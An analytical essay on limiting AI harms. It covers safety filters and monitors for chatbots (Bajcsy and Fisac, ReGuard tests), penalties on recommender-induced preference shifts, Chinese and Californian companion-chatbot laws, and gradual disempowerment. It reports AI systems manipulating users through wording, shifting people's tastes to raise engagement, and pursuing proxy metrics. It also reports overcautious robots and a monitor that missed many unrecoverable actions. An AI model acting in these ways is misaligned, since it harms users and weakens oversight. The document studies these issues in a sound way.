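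The joint state of the game combines the state of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the system's internal picture of the interaction (for a chatbot, this could be the language model's encoding of the conversation so far). The chatbot acts by replying or doing things online. The person acts by typing, rating a reply or, for example, buying something. These actions change all three parts of the joint state, which then influences what the person and the chatbot do next.

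The system can't observe the person's mind directly, so it has to rely on its own estimate. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore use an inferred failure set, which contains every internal state of the system in which it infers that the person may have come to harm.

The system can't know what the person will do next, so it keeps a predicted range, which is the set of actions the person might take given the interaction so far. The designer decides how wide this range is. At its widest, it includes everything a human being could do. A narrower range might leave out reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful. Choosing the range is a way of specifying the human part of the operational design domain.

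The safe set then becomes

$$\Omega^* = \{z_0 : \exists\,\pi^{\text{AI}}\ \forall\,\pi^{\text{H}}\ \forall\,t \ge 0,\ z_t \notin \mathcal{F}\}$$

Here *z* is the system's internal state, *F* is the inferred failure set, and each π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A state is safe if the system has a policy that avoids failure however the person behaves within the predicted range. This is stricter than Aubin and Frankowska's kernel, which requires only that at least one course avoids failure. A chatbot can choose its own replies, but it can't rely on the user to behave in a way that avoids failure.

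To find the safe set, Bajcsy and Fisac define a safety margin ℓ, which is negative inside the failure set and measures how close the system is to it. The safety value function gives the smallest margin the interaction will ever reach if the system plays as well as possible and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst human behaviour in the range:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{\pi^{\text{H}}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

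A state is in the safe set when *V* is zero or more. For reliance, *V* is the margin 0.80 − *x*, so it is 0.08 for the user who stops at 0.72 and −0.10 for the user who ends at 0.90.

Nobody has to examine every possible future to compute this, because the value of a state follows from the values of the states one step later. Leaving out an average over what the system may observe, the rule is

$$V(z) = \max_{a^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{a^{\text{H}}}\ \min\{\ell(z),\ V(z')\}$$

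where *z′* is the state after both have acted. For a car with a few variables, a computer can solve this quite precisely. For a conversation it can only approximate the answer, and Bajcsy and Fisac propose doing so by having the system learn against a simulated opponent that tries to bring about harm.

### The safety filter and its guarantee

A chatbot that always played this game would be safe but nearly useless, because it would only avoid harm. Bajcsy and Fisac note that if avoiding harm were enough, we could leave the system off. They propose a safety filter that lets the chatbot work normally and overrides it as rarely as possible.

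The filter has a fallback policy designed only to prevent catastrophe. For each action the chatbot proposes, a monitor predicts whether the fallback policy could still keep everyone safe afterwards. An intervention rule allows the proposed action if so and otherwise replaces it, for example with the action the fallback policy would take.

In the reliance example, the fallback is to cut the drift by 0.02 every week. Suppose the chatbot would otherwise leave the drift unchanged for the user with a reliance of 0.70 and a drift of 0.04. The filter allows this for the first week, because reliance would rise to 0.74 and the fallback could still stop it at 0.76. It also allows a second week, because reliance would rise to 0.78 and the fallback could still stop it at exactly 0.80. It blocks a third week, because reliance would reach 0.82. The filter cuts the drift that week and the next, and reliance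 settles at 0.80. Like Aubin and Frankowska's heavy solution, the filter intervenes only at the last moment when it can still keep reliance within the limit.

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem about such filters. If the monitor initially classifies the system's state as safe under the fallback policy, and the person's behaviour stays within the predicted range, then the filtered system never enters its inferred failure set, whatever the chatbot's normal policy would do. This is because the filter allows an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which by assumption keeps the system safe, so there is a safe way to continue at every step.

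This holds even with a poor fallback, but the filter then steps in earlier and more often because the fallback can rescue the system from fewer states. The monitor's estimate of what the fallback can achieve has to be accurate, and the predicted range of user behavior has to include what people really do. Retraining on users' conversations could undermine both conditions.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the system never reaches a state in which it judges that the person may have come to harm. A chatbot that cannot detect some kind of harm could therefore cause that harm without violating the guarantee.

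Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge a gap between the theorem and a working product. Engineers in some other fields can hope to guarantee that a system won't fail unless a stated assumption breaks. For systems built on learned models, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, which allow very rare events with terrible consequences. If 100 million weekly users (their figure for ChatGPT in 2023) each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million conversations would mean 100 failures a week.

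### Tests in driving, shopping and driver assistance

When Bajcsy and Fisac proposed the filter, engineers had built such mechanisms only for machines whose state is a short list of physical quantities. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), advised by Bajcsy and Fisac, built one for language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They start from a weakness of ordinary guardrails, which refuse to act when they classify an output as unsafe. Refusing works for a request for bomb-making instructions, but when an AI system is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer causes the crash.

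Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) that they trained further in a simulator. Pandya and colleagues trained it on the lowest safety margin that a run reaches, as in the value function. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead, so many good steps can outweigh one disaster. ReGuard reads a text description of the situation and estimates, for each possible action, how close the run will eventually come to failure. This estimate serves as the monitor, and the action estimated to stay furthest from failure is the fallback.

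In the first test, ReGuard drove a simulated car past two round obstacles. The car moved at a constant speed, so ReGuard could only steer left, steer right or go straight. A run succeeded if the car reached the far end without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

| Who was driving | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
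| Model trained on single actions, labelled by that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on single actions, labelled by an AI judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT‑5, lowest reasoning setting | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT‑4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Using only text, ReGuard came fairly close to the filter that had perfect information. The two models trained on single actions show that the difficulty lies in working out an action's consequences. Their training differed only in the labels. One did well because its labels came from a filter that had already computed the consequences, while the other did badly because its labels relied on a language model's guesses about them. The general-purpose models had instructions but no training for the task, and newer ones with more time to reason might do much better.

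However, ReGuard's monitor warned of only 56% of the actions that would leave ReGuard unable to recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimated how well the fallback could rescue the car. The theorem depends on this prediction of the fallback's performance, so its guarantee doesn't extend to ReGuard, and they claim no formal guarantee for it.

In the next test, another language model drove the car, and the guardrail stepped in only when it predicted a failure. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it halted the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, which a real car can't do. It did not make cars reach the goal more often.

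They then gave LlamaGuard a way to recover, using the model that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The success rate still didn't improve substantially. LlamaGuard looked only one step ahead, so by the time it detected the danger, it was too late to steer around it. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models tested, because it intervened while its fallback could still help. This comparison is the study's best evidence for limiting the path.

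The shopping test was much smaller. An AI agent had to bring an online cart under a 50-dollar budget by removing at most five items, so removing cheap items early could make success impossible. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without the training. GPT‑4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems, but the result suggests that a capable general model may already plan well enough when a task is familiar.

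The driver-assistance test is the closest to a chatbot, because the system could only give advice. A second language model played the driver. The prompt gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to choose how to word the advice. One version of the driver had no set personality, while the other followed the advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite.

With the ordinary driver, ReGuard's constant advice led to success in 84.9% of runs, against 82.4% for the same model without the training. With the stubborn driver, the rates were 53.3% and 42.9%. In another version, ReGuard gave advice only when it predicted that the driver was about to make a dangerous choice. The ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% when driving alone to 64.2%, and the stubborn driver's rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver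 and 72% with the stubborn driver.

ReGuard adapted its wording to the stubborn driver by stressing the danger and putting the recommended action in capital letters. This isn't surprising, because the prompt specified that only urgency would work. But training on outcomes rewards whatever wording changes a person's behaviour, honest or not. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that others could misuse methods that reason about long interactions to manipulate people. A filter meant to limit a chatbot's influence could itself become quite good at influencing people, and nothing in its training would discourage this unless the designers counted manipulation as a failure.

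No people took part in any of these tests. The simulated driver was a fixed model with a fixed personality, so it couldn't come to trust the adviser more or forget how to drive. The simulator could also report a clear result for each run, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas still lack such reliable signals. Training for the driving test took 400,000 iterations, and nobody can run a year of conversations with each of 400,000 people to see who is harmed. Cursor's engineers faced a milder form of this problem when they found the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it.

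Time scale is another difficulty. Pandya and colleagues discounted the future by 1% per step to make the training work. That hardly matters for a short drive, but if each step were a day of using a chatbot, a harm one year away would count less than 3% as much as a harm today. Designers could discount less, though the system would then have to learn from consequences that arrive hundreds of steps after the reply that caused them.

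### If the filter assumes the worst about people

One objection is that planning for the worst human behaviour makes a system too cautious to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that this has happened in robotics. Engineers who lacked good models of human behaviour made rigidly pessimistic assumptions, and their machines were often overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

In the reliance example, suppose that a busy week at work can add 0.01 to a user's reliance on top of the drift. If the designer assumes that every week might be busy, reliance eventually passes 0.80 from any starting point, so the safe set is empty and the filter has no safe reply for any user. If the designer assumes at most four busy weeks, every figure in the last column of the table falls by 0.04, and the user with a reliance of 0.70 and a drift of 0.04 is still safe.

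Bajcsy and Fisac reply that designers can sensibly narrow the range of predicted user responses. A language model has learned a great deal about how people respond in different situations, so it can suggest what this user might do in this conversation, rather than what anyone might ever do. The driving results partly support them by showing that a system can look ahead without rejecting every action. ReGuard rejected only 1% of the actions after which the car could still have stayed safe, while GPT‑5 rejected 94%. But that test didn't involve a person, so it doesn't show whether a system can avoid being too pessimistic about how people will respond.

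A narrower range of assumed behaviour excludes some people. It may be reasonable for a driving aid to assume that people won't knowingly do dangerous things. But a chatbot sometimes talks to people who are thinking of harming themselves, and the same assumption would exclude the case that matters most. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a range protects people who don't fit the usual pattern better than a forecast does, because it includes unlikely behaviour as well as likely behaviour. This is true only if the designer keeps the range wide, which makes the system more cautious again.

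So the designer can adjust the caution but can't remove it. The designer should probably match the range to the severity of the harm, with a very wide range for suicide or financial ruin and a narrower one for a wasted afternoon. Most conversations carry little risk of the gravest harms, so using a wide range only for those harms would interrupt fewer people than using it for everything.

### Writing down a psychological harm

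The failure set is also hard to specify. A simulator can detect a collision, and a shopping site can add up a cart. Bajcsy and Fisac include psychological harm among the failures that a system must avoid, but they acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the harm it causes. Their example is a chatbot that makes a subtly racist remark and can't detect the remark's effect on the user.

Researchers have suggested four ways to specify failures. Designers can write rules that apply to everyone, as Anthropic did when it trained models against written principles. A language model can supply common sense, such as that people need to avoid electric shocks. Users can state their own needs, such as a severe allergy. The system can also infer needs a user hasn't mentioned, for instance by noticing that a topic distresses them.

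Each of these works less well for slow psychological harm than for a physical injury such as a burnt hand. Written rules can forbid insults and threats, but a user may spend a year unhealthily dependent on a chatbot whose replies are all kind. As for common sense, Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT‑4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a child to make popcorn, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT‑4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate covering it. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal, and their question prompted GPT‑4 to look for harm. A user's own reports are valuable, but someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may not see it as a problem. Inferring unspoken needs could catch more, but the system would have to study its users for signs of past trauma.

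A filter also needs a measure of how far the interaction is from harm. In the shopping test, this distance was measured in dollars. For loneliness, a company might use a questionnaire score or the number of friends a person sees in a week, but the filter would then protect that measure, which isn't quite the same as protecting the person. The shopping test had a small version of this problem. A cart under 50 dollars counted as a success whichever items the agent removed, so removing the baby food and keeping the crisps would have passed.

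A defender of the approach can answer that an incomplete failure set is still useful. Some harms that begin in a conversation have visible results, such as lost savings or missed medication, and a company could set limits for these without defining psychological wellbeing. It could also limit something that tends to come before the harm, as in the reliance example. This is a good answer for the harms in the set, but the limits would not protect against harms left out of it.

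Bajcsy and Fisac's inferred failure set covers more by including every state in which the system infers that harm is possible. For a car, this adds a small margin around each obstacle, but for a vague concept like psychological harm, it could include almost any conversation with someone who is sad. The filter would then keep interrupting the people who most need someone to talk to.

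## Limits on how far a system may shift its users

A company that can't list every psychological harm can instead limit how far its system moves people from the course they would otherwise have taken. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for recommenders. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or values, whatever the cause. Before releasing a recommender, the developer predicts the shifts it would produce and compares them with shifts the developer already trusts. The developer can also train the recommender to keep its shifts close to the trusted ones.

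### Why a recommender may change its users

A short-sighted recommender suggests whatever the user is most likely to enjoy next. Companies including YouTube and Meta have also worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which can maximise engagement over a longer period. Such a system can increase engagement by finding things people like, but also by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, a video service with plenty of angry political clips and few about gardening would get more viewing time if viewers who like gardening became interested in politics.

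A recommender can shift its users' preferences without anyone intending it. The usual measures of engagement neither reward nor penalize such shifts, so a system that completely replaced someone's tastes would score well as long as they kept clicking. Making the recommender short-sighted weakens the incentive to shift preferences but isn't enough. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which short-sighted systems also influenced users in undesirable ways.

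### Predicting a shift before release

A music service's log shows which song a listener played, but not how much they wanted it. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a user's taste as a list of numbers *u*, and a song or other item as a list *x* of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives $x^\top u$, the value of the item to the user.

They then assume a rule for how people choose:

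$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(x \text{ in } s)\; e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

Here *s* is the slate, the list of suggestions on the screen, and *P*(*x* in *s*) is how common that kind of item is on it. People tend to pick what they value, and β sets how consistently they do. A user picks an item they value at 1 about 2.7 times as often as an equally common item they value at 0 if β is 1, and about 55 times as often if β is 4.

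A neural network can use this rule to learn users' tastes from their choices. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and estimates their next taste, and the rule converts that estimate into a prediction of what they will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people picked.

To test a new recommender, the developer starts from a real user's history. The new recommender proposes a slate, the model simulates the user's choice, and the developer adds both to the history. The network then estimates the user's taste again, and the cycle repeats. Simulating many futures for many users lets the developer forecast how the new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it.

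The history may be a problem because an older recommender has already influenced these users. A developer who forecasts from today's tastes would treat any earlier damage as normal. Carroll and colleagues suggest using a second network to estimate a user's tastes on arrival from their later choices. The developer can then simulate how those tastes would have changed under a different recommender.

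Any estimate of what users want depends heavily on the rule assumed for how their wants lead to choices. Someone who always plays the first song may love it, or may not bother to scroll down. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, since otherwise the developer would have to infer both what people want and how they choose from the same clicks. In their simulation, a somewhat wrong rule did little damage. It also made predictions of users' choices worse, which a real company could notice.

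### Safe shifts and the two baselines

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad preference shift. They name some "safe shifts", courses of change that they trust to be fairly harmless, and flag a recommender for investigation if its users would end up far from them. They measure the distance like this:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

To calculate *D*, the developer takes the value of each item the user picks, judged by the user's tastes at that time, and subtracts its value under the safe tastes. The developer then adds up these differences over time and averages the total over possible outcomes. *D* is large when people enjoy things they would not have enjoyed if their tastes had stayed on the safe course.

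The result depends on the baseline against which the developer judges the system's influence. In the simpler of the two baselines, the user's initial preferences stay the same, so any change counts as a departure. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" because people's tastes change all the time without anyone manipulating them.

Their other baseline allows for such change. Ideally, it would be how a person's tastes would develop if they knew about everything on offer and fully controlled that development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues use the way a user's tastes would change with a recommender that made random suggestions. They call these changes natural preference shifts.

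The distance depends on which taste we compare the user's current taste with. Suppose a taste is a direction on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the taste. A recommender moves a user from 130 degrees to 190 degrees, where they pick an item that suits them perfectly, so its value to them is 1. Under their initial taste, the item would have been worth cos 60° = 0.5, so picking it adds 0.5 to the distance. If we instead compare with the taste they would have had after random suggestions, and that taste is at 100 degrees, the item would have been worth cos 90° = 0, so picking it adds 1.

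A baseline of random suggestions isn't neutral, however, because it removes the recommender's influence but leaves the catalogue's. If most of a service's videos are sensational, the "natural" course may well lead towards sensational videos. There is also a dispute about whether a person's earlier, present or considered preferences should count at all.

As an operating limit, the proposal lacks a permitted range, because Carroll and colleagues don't set a value of *D* that is too high.

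### The simulated experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing the true ones. The users' tastes were directions on a circle, and all began near 130 degrees. At each step, a user picked an item according to the choice rule and then, following an idea from economics, partly chose their own next taste. Users leaned towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, but kept some of what they already valued.

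The designers also made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people there. They acknowledge that this incentive doesn't exist in every real service. The experiment shows what can happen when the incentive exists, but provides little evidence of how common it is.

They trained ordinary recommenders to maximise engagement. The penalised versions had to maximise the sum of three quantities with equal weight: the value of the chosen items under the user's current tastes, under their initial tastes, and under the tastes they would have developed naturally. These are the averages over 1,000 simulated runs, with full knowledge of how the users worked:

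| Recommender | Value under current tastes | Value under initial tastes | Value under natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender was the most engaging and changed its users the most, gathering them in one part of the circle. The penalised long-horizon version had the highest total. The short-sighted recommender's total was 40% lower than the penalised version's, and the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's total was 35% lower than the short-sighted one's.

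That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the penalised version was trained to maximise this total. It does show that a recommender can respond to the penalty and still engage people. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised version's engagement as slightly lower. It is only about 8% lower than the short-sighted version's, but about 30% lower than the ordinary long-horizon version's, a drop few companies would consider slight.

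The table also shows that the distance can be negative. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the items were worth on average 5.28 under users' current tastes and 6.21 under their initial tastes, so the distance from initial preferences is −0.93. Negative values make the distance awkward to use as a limit, because in an average they could offset large positive values for other users. A developer could avoid this by checking each user separately.

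A real company wouldn't know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with their learned model of users. The penalised long-horizon recommender still reached a total of 15.52, judged by the simulated users' true behaviour, compared with 3.36 for the ordinary one. This is the most encouraging result because the user model had learned only from slates and choices, which companies already record.

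But when the learned model was also used to evaluate the recommenders, it estimated that ordinary recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a company could rely on it here to choose between two candidates. However, a company that required a minimum total of, say, 7 would have approved a recommender whose true total was less than half of that. An operating limit is also a threshold, so enforcing one requires accurate totals as well as a correct ranking.

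The interactions in the training data were also only ten steps long, and the recommenders could choose between just six types of slate. Real people change their tastes for reasons unrelated to what is on offer, such as a new belief about the world, and the model would need far more varied data to learn this. Carroll and colleagues also note that the model's "preferences" explain choices made in the moment and may differ from what a person wants in the long run.

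Applying the method to a chatbot would take further work. A chatbot usually writes one reply instead of offering a list, so the developer would need another rule for how wants lead to behaviour. The random baseline also has no obvious counterpart, since the developer would learn very little from random replies about how a person would have changed without the chatbot.

### China's reminders and dependence warnings

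Lawmakers have adopted cruder limits on how long people use a chatbot and how companies design it. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that five Chinese government bodies jointly published rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, the rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and keep up an emotional interaction with the public. Customer service bots, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve a continuing emotional interaction.

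Article 18 requires the provider to remind users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch the time. If the provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also tell them, by a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that AI generated the content.

The trigger for dependence is the closest these rules come to limiting change in the user. But they don define a test or score for dependence, so each provider has to decide what counts as excessive. The required response is also weak, because someone who has confided in a companion app for months presumably knows that it is software.

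Other articles restrict how providers design the service. Providers may not flatter or indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. Providers also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. This limits one way that users change the system.

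A provider must do a safety assessment when it launches a service or adds features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service. None of these triggers is a change in the users themselves, so a stable product whose users are slowly becoming more dependent might not need a new assessment. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

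### California's move from reminders to time limits

California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm for users of any age. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

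According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the law would have gone further by requiring reminders for all users and restricting both unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more. The final law does not restrict these rewards.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter law for children. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

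The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces the three-hour reminder with default settings for everyone under 18. These settings limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change them. For users aged 16 and over, the text makes some allowance for memory if the operator has effective safeguards. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone.

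| Rule | Users | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 18 | Everyone | Every two hours of continuous use | Reminder to watch the time |
| China, Article 18 | Everyone | Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Prominent notice that AI generated the content |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | Reminder to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human |
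| California, SB 1119 | Under 18 | One hour in a session, or two hours in a day | End of use, unless a parent has changed the setting |

The time limits and most other duties apply from 1 July 2027, but the law itself takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Since SB 1119 deletes the old duties towards known minors, California may have neither the old reminder nor the new time limits for the six months in between.

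The effect of a time limit depends on its exact wording. Someone who uses a companion app for an hour and 50 minutes, three times a day, spends five and a half hours on it without reaching China's two-hour trigger. California's limit on total daily use would stop a child who did this, but it only counts chatbots that one operator controls, so the child could continue with another company's.

Hours also measure exposure, and are a poor guide to its effects. A child could spend an hour with a chatbot practising French or being told that nobody else understands them. SB 1119 addresses part of this difference by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, discouraging breaks, praising children excessively, or claiming a special understanding based on their relationship. Trials of chatbot use can test how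 closely time spent tracks harm.

Turning off memory is a more direct limit on co-evolution, because it stops a chatbot from adapting to one child over many conversations. The law still lets the operator keep information it needs for the child's safety. Newsom also signed AB 1709, which would bar certain platforms from offering "addictive" features to users under 16, including autoplay and feeds of recommended content. A developer following Carroll and colleagues would instead measure how far such a feed shifts its users.

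### Learning, recovery and welcome persuasion

Many people use these systems because they want to change, whether by discovering music, learning a language or giving up a bad habit. A limit on change could prevent that. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also don't want a system designed to keep people's preferences static.

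Suppose someone watches betting tips every evening and wants to stop. A recommender that gradually interested them in playing football instead would increase the distance from their initial preferences, and also from their natural preference shifts unless random videos would have had the same effect. The penalised training gives no separate credit for recovery. It rewards the recommender partly for choosing items that the person would have valued when they were still gambling.

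Carroll and colleagues' framework does allow a developer to treat several courses of change as safe, which might include recovery. But it averages the user's distances from those courses, so a user who follows one of them exactly can still get a nonzero distance. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to two courses it considers safe, staying the same and giving up gambling. A user who gives up gambling completely might be at a distance of 0 from that course and 1 from staying the same, for an average of 0.5. A fairly simple remedy for this part of the objection is to measure the distance to the nearest safe course, which would be 0 here. The developer would still have to decide which changes count as safe.

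Another remedy is to have a large distance trigger a review instead of blocking the recommender, which fits the proposal to investigate recommenders whose users depart from the safe shifts. A reviewer who found that people were giving up gambling could then approve the recommender. This works for a product release, which happens at a definite time, but reviewers would struggle to keep up with a system that changes every few hours.

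Lawmakers have partly avoided the problem by restricting methods of influence rather than the amount. China's rules forbid psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights, but a chatbot may still use good arguments to persuade someone to see a doctor. A ban on methods doesn't cover dependence that grows out of kind replies. Time limits can also restrict harmless use. If the law counts a chatbot as a companion, a child could use up the two-hour daily limit on homework, though a parent with a linked account can raise it.

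A sensible compromise might be to set a separate limit for each subject. A person who asks a chatbot for help with drinking less has invited it to change their desire to drink, but not their politics. Carroll and colleagues describe taste as a list of numbers, so a developer could penalise shifts in some numbers but not others, provided that each corresponds to a recognisable subject.

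## Limits for society as a whole

A chatbot could stay below every capability threshold, leave each of its users better off, and still contribute to serious harm. Suppose people in a town start asking chatbots for local news instead of visiting the newspaper's website. They save time and the answers are accurate. But the newspaper loses its advertising income and closes, and nobody reports on the town council any more, which also harms some residents who have never used a chatbot. Testing the model would reveal no problem, and the users would say they were satisfied.

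To catch this sort of harm, someone has to set a limit on the combined effect of many systems and many users.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this reasoning to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or declines beyond recovery. Most earlier writing on existential risk from AI concerned decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In one thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until another event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

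In an example with invented numbers, a society has a resilience of 100 and collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience, so it survives a shock of 40. Five AI-related problems then each reduce its resilience by 14. One problem alone would leave it at 86, so a rule that allowed each problem to reduce resilience by up to 15 would permit all five. Together they leave it at 30, and the society now collapses under a shock of 40. The real combined loss could be larger than the sum, because Kasirzadeh expects the problems to amplify one another.

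Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are busy with crises at home.

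This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely such a collapse is. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

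Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which would track critical thresholds and look for early warnings. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests setting the thresholds from risk assessments, past trends and expert consensus, and updating them regularly. Their values are outside the paper's scope, so the argument supports having a limit for society but doesn't establish where it should be.

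### Institutions that need people less

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a possible outcome other than collapse. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and thinking. This concerns whole populations, unlike the loss of independent judgement that researchers look for in single conversations.

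Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI systems did most of the work, the government could tax the companies that ran them instead, and that reason would weaken. Employers would also have less reason to listen to staff whose work they no longer needed. People could still vote and spend money, but they would have lost one of their main sources of influence.

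*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system and does better than its rivals, so the rivals adopt one too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. People notice only then that the systems have been pursuing measures of success, such as profit or viewing time, that don't quite match what is good for people.

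The domains also affect each other. A company that no longer needs many workers may use its wealth to influence the government, which then has even less reason to protect those workers. Each AI system adopted along the way could pass its tests, and its adopters would probably report being pleased with it.

### Owners, late responses and resistance

People could lose their wages and still own most of the wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the theory, argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Human consumers would also still decide which films, songs and ideas succeed. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people, and it is hard to explain how all humans would lose power unless the AI systems are misaligned,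 meaning they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The critique's rough guess is that everyone losing power even though the technical alignment problem has been solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but most people still would, so there is still a harm to limit. A useful limit would have to cover how income and influence are distributed among people, as well as how much goes to AI systems. If a regulator required only that humans receive at least 90% of all income, for example, an economy in which a thousand families received everything would meet the requirement.

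The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better, perhaps with help from AI. That is plausible if the problem stays reversible, but less reassuring here, because the theory predicts that people will lose the means of responding, and the change may be hard to see before it becomes abrupt. In an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter who appears to be one of the theory's authors also doubts that good AI advisers would be enough. Several states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, since the diplomats might compete to make threats they could not withdraw. The commenter isn't certain, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody has tested at the relevant scale.

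In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories leave out people's resistance. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that worsens the problems, but little that would slow them. People have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions differ, whereas Kulveit's group predicts global, permanent disempowerment.

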